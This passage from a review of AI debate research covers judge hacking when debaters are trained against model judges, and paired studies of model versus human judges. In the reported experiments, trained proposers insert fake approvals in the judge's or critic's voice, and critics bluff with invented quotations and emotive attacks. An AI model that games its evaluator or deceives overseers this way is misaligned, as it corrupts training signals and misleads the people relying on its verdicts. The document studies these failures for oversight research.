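*Deep Ignorance* provides filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture and amount of training, which would allow a useful first experiment. An experimenter could train both to act as judges and show them identical debates on biology. If the unfiltered judge sided with the honest debater more often, the difference would be an estimate of how much the knowledge contributes to a verdict. Debates on history would serve as a control, since the two judges should do equally well there. The experimenter could also test feigned ignorance by telling the unfiltered judge to ignore what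 it knows about biology and comparing its verdicts with the filtered judge's.

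## What happens when debaters are trained against a model judge?

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary models prompted to argue. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method in which a model debates itself and learns to make the kinds of arguments that win over the judge. The judge then faces debaters that have adapted to it over thousands of debates, so its mistakes matter more.

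### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to a question, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make the better-rewarded answers more likely. When a model judge provides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Because the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, training also reinforces any behavior that gets a wrong answer approved.

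Even a rare error is enough. Suppose that one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that makes the judge completely certain, and that the judge is slightly less certain about every other answer. Someone who reads a single random answer has a 1% chance of seeing the phrase. If she draws 100 answers and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Training makes a similar selection at every step, each time starting from a model that already uses the phrase a little more. This leads to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

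Models also learn a judge's errors more easily than they learn the subject. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the main experiment on this question, includes a training run on only a fifth of its maths problems. With fewer problems, a model scored against an answer key did much worse on new ones, while the reward of a model scored by a judge fell far less. The researchers' explanation is that a judge's weakness is much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A trick learned on a few questions may therefore work on all of them.

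### Early attempts with hidden texts

The first attempts used two-option QuALITY questions and assigned each debater a side. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one attempt with a trained judge and debaters trained through self-play. The attempt did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The researchers first trained the judge to be calibrated, so that answers it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. An uncalibrated judge that sides with nearly every consultant, like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiments, puts little pressure on a debater to improve. They then trained the debaters with a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair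 more likely. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, training did not significantly improve judge accuracy in any of the study's consultancy formats.

These debaters argued about a story the judge could not see, and one of them always had to defend the wrong answer, even after training. Such an experiment can measure whether the judge improves, but developers mainly want to know whether the model gives better answers after training.

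### Maths solutions with and without a critic

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The larger model started out slightly worse than the judge at the competition-style maths problems but soon overtook it.

In the simplest arrangement, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. In a debate, a critic first attacks the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A longer version gives the proposer a reply. One model plays both roles under different prompts, and it can reason privately before it writes. The judge reads each exchange eight times, independently. If *k* of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the rewards are

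$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \frac{k}{8} \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{k}{8}$$

apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit. The researchers had an answer key but kept it out of training, except in one comparison run where it replaced the judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6 |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7 |
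| Answer key | 77.3 |

If training without a critic is the baseline and training on the answer key is the ceiling, the critic recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the performance gap. That is a gain of two percentage points, and the ratio depends heavily on a ceiling that comes from a single run. At the lower end of that run's 95% interval, 75.85%, the same two points would amount to about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

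After accuracy peaked, it fell in training without a critic even as the reward kept rising, but it stayed close to its peak with a critic. This matters more than the difference at the peak, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. The 45% figure compares both methods at their peaks, so it leaves out this advantage.

To follow the judge itself, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can be written as

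$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{v\,(1-v)}}$$

Here *a* is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved, *b* the share of wrong solutions that it approved, *c* the share of all solutions that were correct, and *v* the share of all solutions that it approved. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one that approves correct and wrong solutions equally often scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If it later approves 74 of the correct ones and 22 of the wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.24, while the proposer's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.96 even though the number of correct solutions is the same. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

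Part of that difference may come from the debaters having less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debates to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. However, matches between proposers and critics from different stages of training showed that both sides improved early on and had roughly stopped improving after about 40% of the steps. This suggests that the debates had stabilized and that hacking was not just about to begin. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would better separate the two explanations.

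### What the proposer and the critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a nonexistent critic, as if they had already approved its work. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

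One of the published examples concerns a secretary's in-box. During the day a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile, in order, and the secretary takes the top one whenever there is time to type. At lunch we learn that she has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might she type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that she types it first. Any of the first seven letters may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places for letter 9 and one further case in which it is already done, so the correct number is

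$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name in the debates) and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The judge repeated the argument for 128 and approved it. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic present, the proposer did not learn impersonation, though it still took shortcuts. The critic changed more. Its prompt called it an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward affected the critic's behaviour more than the instructions did.

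Many of the critic's objections were useful. In one problem about the minimum of an expression, the critic pointed out that the proposer's answer depended on a value that no permitted numbers could produce, and the judge confirmed this step by step. Other objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, and seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts.

This balance depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that training with debate probably leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restricts the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

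Other attempts to protect the judge from hacking failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than showing it one. A fixed critic that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic.

The researchers also trained a critic using the answer key. It learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that its initial verdict was too hard to change. A critic that can recognize correct solutions is therefore not enough for debate to work, and some judges may be harder to correct than to mislead.

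### When the judge can't do the work itself

The standard judge could solve most of the problems alone, so the researchers also tested a weaker version with hidden reasoning switched off and written answers limited to fewer than 50 words.

The critic then began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply helped. With a reply, the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate as the standard judge's did without one, and final accuracy was nearly the same. The replies were also full of capitals and accusations, but the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics.

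The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge. An experimenter who uses a strong model in place of a layperson might therefore leave out the reply, even though the layperson needs it. She would also see less bluffing than with a weaker judge.

### Better answers from a worse judge

A second group ran a similar experiment at about the same time but emphasized the opposite result. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B solving competition math problems from the MATH dataset, and its judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter format, the judge decided after a proposal and one critique, while the longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

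The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, its final accuracy in both debate formats fell between the results of training without a critic and training on the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. But in the longer format the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format it often agreed with the proposal in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when nobody could reply.

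It seems odd that a misled judge could still train a better proposer. The explanation lies in how the algorithm uses the reward. It compares each solution with other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes a solution more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the average. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. This judge is useless for deciding whether to accept an answer, but a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still makes correct solutions more likely.

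Someone who wants only a better proposer can therefore tolerate a judge that is wrong in this way. Such a judge is a more serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on its verdicts or does not want to train a model to make spurious accusations. The proposer benefits only if the judge's errors affect correct and wrong solutions alike. In the Gemini experiment, the impersonation helped wrong solutions win, and accuracy fell.

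The researchers present their results as an illustration. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for runs without a critic.

### Picking the best of many answers

Because training runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tried to predict where training would lead without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The longest version took more than 52,000 calls to the debater and cost about $500 per question.

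The researchers imitated optimisation by favouring the entries that the judge scored highly. If they rank *N* solutions from worst to best and imagine drawing *n* of them at random with replacement, the solution with rank *i* is the best one drawn with probability

$$P(i) = \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks higher, and the second removes the cases in which all of them rank lower. With 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic works the same way, except that selection favours critiques that lower the judge's score. Since the two settings are independent, the researchers could optimise one side without optimising the other.

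Optimising only the proposer led to judge hacking on programming problems, where its win rate rose but its accuracy fell. On grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic eliminated judge hacking on the programming problems and reduced it on formal proofs. Adding a reply to the critic improved results on programs and puzzles but made them worse on proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better than debate.

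Having a critic helped, but selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one made little difference in most settings. This may be why more critiques can still be useful.

One published example shows how a critique can win for the wrong reason. A program used a formula for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique and 0% after a strong one, which tested the formula on a centre with two arms of length one. The formula gives 6, and the critique said the answer should be 4. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end from there takes three more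 steps on average. The critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the value, and the judge could not write out a check because it could answer only "yes" or "no".

Selection can also miss effects of training because it only picks from what the model already writes, while training can make a behaviour common that was almost absent at the start. It also works on one question at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that works across questions, such as impersonating the judge. The main results covered only 28 questions.

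### Why the results differ

| | Gemini training | Qwen training | Selection by Arcadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Maths with much left to learn | Maths the model could mostly solve | Programs, puzzles and proofs the model usually got wrong |
| Main judge | Smaller Gemini model that reasons at length | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B answering in one word |
| Critic's space | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
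| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer in the longer format | Critic | Critic, or proposer in the longer format |
| Critic learns? | Yes | Yes | Only by selection |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference from the Qwen experiment mainly to the tasks. If a proposer is usually right from the start, an honest critic has few errors to report, and a critic that must win can do so only by exaggerating. The paper also suggests that the Qwen group limited the length of its model's reasoning because the dataset was easy. This explanation fits *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which a critic helped only when it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. When the Qwen group used the debaters' own model as the judge, that judge was nearly perfect at the start, and results hardly differed between formats.

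The word limit probably matters at least as much. The Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge before the researchers restricted it, and it bluffed whenever the judge was weak. The experiments agree on that point and differ mostly in whether the researchers had found a way to restrain the critic. Nobody has varied the task, the limit and the judge separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

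The disagreement about whether the critic needs training is harder to resolve. A fixed critic did not help in the Gemini experiment, while a prompted critic provided nearly all of the benefit in Arcadia's. A proposer under long training can learn to get past a fixed critic, and selection from 50 solutions may be too weak to show this. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer starts to exploit the ordinary one.

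### Would the same tricks fool people?

If a trick works only on models, a human judge would be safer than these experiments suggest. Impersonation is the most likely example. A model judge reads the proposer's solution and the rest of the debate as a single stream of text, so a sentence announcing that the judge is convinced may influence what it writes next. A person who read the same sentence under the proposer's name would more likely find it strange or suspicious. A person should also catch invented quotations easily if she has the solution in front of her and takes the time to look.

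Length, confidence and relentless criticism might also sway human judges. The detective experiment gave some evidence that manipulative rhetoric influences human verdicts, at least when it has already misled a model. The model judge's assessments also grew steadily shorter, as a tired human reviewer's might after many well-presented solutions, though presumably for a different reason.

Two older studies measured people's responses to trained models directly. One of them, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained a small model to check solutions to grade-school maths problems and a larger model to write either correct or wrong solutions that the checker would accept. As the models' training progressed, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. Clarity that helped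 the small model also helped people, and some of the deception also worked on them.

The study retrained its checker repeatedly, so a crude trick that worked on one version could fail on the next. The judge in the Gemini experiment never changed, so impersonation could keep working throughout training. Debaters trained against a fixed judge may therefore learn more tricks specific to that judge, which makes their success a less reliable sign of how people would respond.

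In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested ordinary training on human feedback, with no instruction to deceive. The trained models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. After the models were trained, people given a few minutes per answer approved about 24 percentage points more of the incorrect answers on QuALITY and 18 points more on programming problems. Human judges therefore make errors that training can teach models to exploit, even if some of those errors differ from a model judge's.

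Neither study had two opposing debaters, and both used models that are now old. A direct test would show people debates from the beginning and end of a training run like the Gemini one. If people's wrongful approvals rose along with the model judge's, the model would be a reasonable stand-in for studying hacking, even if its overall accuracy differed from theirs.

### Testing with a judge the debaters have not met

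A cheaper check is to have a held-out judge, a second model not used in training, evaluate debates from different stages of training. If the debates become more persuasive to the training judge but not to the held-out judge, the debaters have probably learned something specific to the training judge.

Agreement between the two judges is harder to interpret. Suppose the training judge's approval rate rises from 60% to 95% during training, while the held-out judge's rises from 60% to 85%. Without an answer key, the experimenter may conclude that 25 points of the training judge's 35-point rise reflect better solutions and only 10 reflect hacking. If the proposer's real accuracy has stayed at 60%, the same tricks have misled both judges, and the check has missed 25 of the 35 points of hacking.

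Shared errors like these are likely. Yang and colleagues found that judges' mistakes were correlated even across model families. In the Qwen experiment, the critic's harsh tone worked on the Llama judge and, more slowly, on the Qwen judge, although different companies developed the two models. Each judge was used in a separate training run, so this was not a held-out test, but the result does suggest a common weakness.

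The experimenter can choose a held-out judge that differs as much as possible from the training judge, or mix in problems with known answers. Known answers are the stronger check because they expose errors that all the judges share, but they are unavailable for the open-ended tasks where developers would most want to use debate.

### Can a jury resist better than a judge?

A developer could also have several judges decide the verdict, instead of keeping the second judge for a test. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate.

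The idea draws on Condorcet's jury theorem. If *M* jurors, an odd number, decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k} p^k (1-p)^{M-k}$$

With nine jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes jurors are better than chance and are not influenced by each other or by any outside factor. A skilled debater threatens both assumptions. If it finds a topic on which each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, so the jury does worse than any of its members. Voudouris warns that juries can amplify shared biases in this way.

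Dependence between jurors also reduces the benefit of combining their verdicts when every juror is competent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but all three used the same underlying model, and the actual figure was 87.7%. The eight verdicts in the Gemini experiment are even less independent, because they come from one judge reading the same text. Averaging them reduces random variation but doesn't remove any of the judge's systematic weaknesses.

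The size of the majority carries information too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it leads by *d* votes:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

If fourteen independent jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. A jury could therefore give debaters a smaller reward for a narrow win. The vote margin would be misleading if the jurors shared a blind spot, since a trick that fooled them all would earn a unanimous vote and the largest reward.

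*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that juries of different open-weight models can beat their best member on fixed material, but training debaters against a jury would put it under more pressure. If a majority of nine jurors decides, a trick wins the debate only if it fools at least five, so the debaters would stop using tricks that work on only a few jurors and concentrate on those that work on most. Jurors whose errors looked independent before training could then make the same mistakes on the debates that training produces, so an experimenter would need to measure the correlation between their errors again as the debaters improve.

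## Do results with model judges hold for people?

The most direct way to test whether a model can stand in for a human judge is a paired study, which runs the same protocol with both. A model can agree with people in four ways. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without help, 70% after a consultancy and 80% after a debate. The model agrees with them on levels if it is also right about 80% of the time after a debate. It agrees on gains if debate adds 20 points to its accuracy, whatever its accuracy was without help. It agrees on the ranking of protocols if it also does best after a debate and worst without help. It agrees on single verdicts if it picks the same answer as a person would in each debate.

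A model judge can match people on one measure and not on another. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, it may match a 20-point gain in people's accuracy but still poorly predict how often people are right. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time may give the same verdict in every debate, or in only 40% if they never make a mistake on the same question.

### The same gain with a hidden story

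In the paired study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters argued for three rounds about a QuALITY story that the judges could not see, using at most 150 words per argument. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, both played the debaters and was the main model judge, so this judge was as capable as the debaters but lacked the story. In the final test, people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

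| Accuracy (%), from Khan and colleagues | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Debate added 28 points to the scores of both the human judges and the model judge. The exact match is partly luck, because the human score without help comes from a different set of questions. Both kinds of judge also did better with debate than with consultancy, but people scored 12 points higher than the model after a debate and 24 points higher after a consultancy. The model tended to accept whatever a consultant told it, so consultancy helped it much less than it helped people. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 22 points for the model but by 10 for people, so a test with only the model would have overstated debate's advantage for people.

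Even the agreement between model and human gains depends on how gains are measured. The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered 28 points of its 44.5-point performance gap, or 63%. Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story, and used 89%, from the original QuALITY study, as a minimum for what they would score. Debate recovered 97% of the human gap if people with the story would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%.

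GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when judging the same transcripts as people, who were underconfident after debates. In about a quarter of cases, the model was more than 98% confident even though it reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Questioning the debaters did not change people's accuracy but lowered model judges' accuracy.

### What selecting persuasive arguments did

Khan and colleagues also studied what happens as debaters become more persuasive. Each debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This selection does not require knowing the correct answer. The team produced 20 debaters by varying the underlying model and the amount of selection, then ranked them in a tournament with chess-style ratings.

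The model judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. The trend also held for two judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, whose preferences had not guided the selection. With a single consultant, however, selection made dishonest consultants relatively more convincing, and the judge's accuracy fell.

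There is less evidence for people, because they did not judge the tournament, only debates by three of its debaters. The model judges had rated these three at 141, 79 and −60. People were more accurate with the highest-rated debater than with the other two, but about equally accurate with those two, despite the 139-point gap between them. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models find different things persuasive.

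It is also unclear how much the selection itself helped people. In the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy after debates without questions from the judge ranged from 86% to 92%, and one of those experiments used no selection. The debates in each experiment covered a different set of questions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

### People who already have an opinion about COVID-19

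*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on COVID-19, a subject many have strong feelings about, unlike a story they have never read. The researchers took 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates on Prolific, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each participant rated a claim true or false, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then rated the claim again. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

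| Human accuracy (%) before and after, from Rahman and colleagues | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate added about seven points to the accuracy of both sceptics and people with mainstream views. The paper's most prominent figure is that people with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of these participants kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps sceptics are warier of a confident adviser. But in an analysis that allowed for each person judging many claims, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much debate helped them (p = 0.13).

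A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also covers claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points for human judges across the two subjects.

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it personas that copied the participants' age, gender, education, politics, type of neighbourhood and beliefs about COVID-19. They also tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B without personas. Debate beat consultancy for every model judge, as it did for people.

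After a debate, the models without personas were almost exactly as accurate as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. The personas were supposed to make GPT-4o more like the participants, but they raised its accuracy to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew whom they were addressing. This helps someone who wants an accurate overseer, but it makes the model a worse predictor of how often people will be right.

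### The same accuracy, but different verdicts

Rahman and colleagues also compared single verdicts by having GPT-4o judge the same sessions as the participants. After debates, it gave the same verdict as the person in 67.9% of cases without a persona and 66.1% with one. The researchers tested these figures against 50%, which is too low a bar. Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If people are right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, unrelated mistakes would give an agreement of

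$$hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

For GPT-4o without a persona, the agreement expected from accuracy alone is 0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302, or 58.0%. Actual agreement was about ten points higher. With a persona, accuracy rose to 78.5% and expected agreement to 61.5%, but actual agreement was less than five points above that. By this measure, the persona made the model more accurate but less like the person it was imitating. In consultancies, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%, so they may help more when the judge hears only one side.

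A model with almost the same accuracy as people still disagreed with them in about a third of debates. Whether that is a lot depends on how often two people disagree about the same debate. If two people also disagree a third of the time, the model predicts a person's verdict as well as another person would.

### Ten scientific discoveries

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) seems to contradict the earlier results. It used ten topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general belief, a false one and ten specific questions. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think it only funded research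 into them.

Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and each person saw a single debate or consultancy. The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people. Participants in two other experiments read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others, so those initial verdicts measure the same effect.

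| Human accuracy (%), from the discoveries experiments | People | Before debate | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | +11.0 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | +3.8 |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5 | 58.6 | +10.2 |

The combined row is calculated from the other three. Of these 324 people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, a gain of about 10 points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 16). This is a better estimate than 16.3 because the first group started well below 50%, and people who guess twice tend to drift back towards 50% without any help. The combined group started close to 50%, so this drift can't explain its gain.

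Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy. Among the 80 people who spoke to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

In one condition, the model judges relied on knowledge from their training. In the other, the prompt gave them a true or false general belief about the topic. The people in the last row already held their beliefs.

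| Accuracy (%) before and after debate | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief | Average of both beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
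| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| People, debate only | – | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Three small open models became less accurate, the worst falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Even here, the ranking of protocols is roughly the same for people and models. People were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and 48.8% after a consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that also judged consultancies, was right 78.9% of the time after a debate and 76.6% after a consultancy when it had no assigned belief, and 50.8% and 48.0% when it had one. Its differences are too small to count as evidence that debate is better, but both are in the same direction as the difference for people.

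### Do people and models differ in kind?

The title of the study suggests that debate corrects people but not weaker models. The figures support a narrower conclusion.

Without assigned beliefs, the models started with far more knowledge than people did, and this leakage left them little room to improve. GPT-5.2 looks better than people if we measure the share of errors removed instead of points gained, because debate removed 37% of its errors and only 20% of those in the combined human sample.

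Assigning beliefs to the model judges brought their average accuracy close to 50%, but it did not make them resemble people. One group of models was nearly always right and another was nearly always wrong. People's general beliefs were only loosely connected to their specific answers, with the two matching 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the models with assigned beliefs. The models were also much surer of their first answers than people were.

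More importantly, the models were assigned these beliefs by a prompt and did not hold them the way people do. The prompt told them to respond from the assigned perspective throughout, but also allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that keeps its false belief may be staying in its assigned role, as the prompt asked.

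The models also differed widely. With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9. Both gains were significant and close to the 10.2 points gained by the combined human sample, which started from a similar level. An experimenter who had used only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have concluded that it predicted people's gain very well.

The small open models were swayed by the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's arguments came first and 42.4% when they came second. Its average accuracy over both orders suggests that the debate harmed its judgment, but much of the loss comes from this position bias.

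The best evidence for a real difference between model and human judges is that GPT-5.2, when given a false belief, moved further from the truth, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while people with false beliefs moved towards it in all of the debate experiments. But only 45 people with false beliefs took part in the main experiment, and their rise from 20.0% to 44.4% was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The human samples are large enough to show that debate helped overall, but too small to measure precisely how it affected people with each kind of belief.

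### Panels of judges

The discoveries study also tested whether several judges do better than one. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

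The assigned beliefs explain much of this contrast. In every panel of three models, two judges had one belief and the third had the opposite one, so the vote mostly reproduced the majority's belief. Panels where most judges began with the true belief were right 95.5% of the time after the debate, compared with 12.1% for panels where most began with the false one. For human groups sorted in the same way, the figures were 83.3% and 41.7%. The human vote could correct more mistakes because people kept to their original beliefs less than the models did.

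Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence kept rising. It lowered the accuracy of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models.

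Pooling verdicts can affect human and model judges differently, even when the text is hidden from them. Khan and colleagues found that pooling several people's verdicts made them more accurate after both debates and consultancies. Pooling repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by about four points after debates but slightly lowered it after consultancies. Several people may question a consultant in different ways, whereas repeated verdicts from one model reflect the same tendency to accept a consultant's claims. Even if one model predicts one person's verdicts reasonably well, pooled verdicts from that model may not predict those of a group of people.

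### Why a hidden text brings the judges together

People and models can agree about hidden texts and disagree about prior beliefs even if they weigh evidence in exactly the same way. In a simple model of belief, a judge multiplies the odds she gives to the true answer by the strength of the evidence:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = k \cdot \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

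Suppose a debate favours the truth with a strength of *k* = 3.

| Illustrative judge | Probability of the true answer before | After | Change in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read the story | 50% | 75% | From a guess to right |
| Leans towards the false answer | 40% | 67% | From wrong to right |
| Firmly believes the false answer | 10% | 25% | None, still wrong |
| Already knows the answer | 90% | 96% | None, still right |

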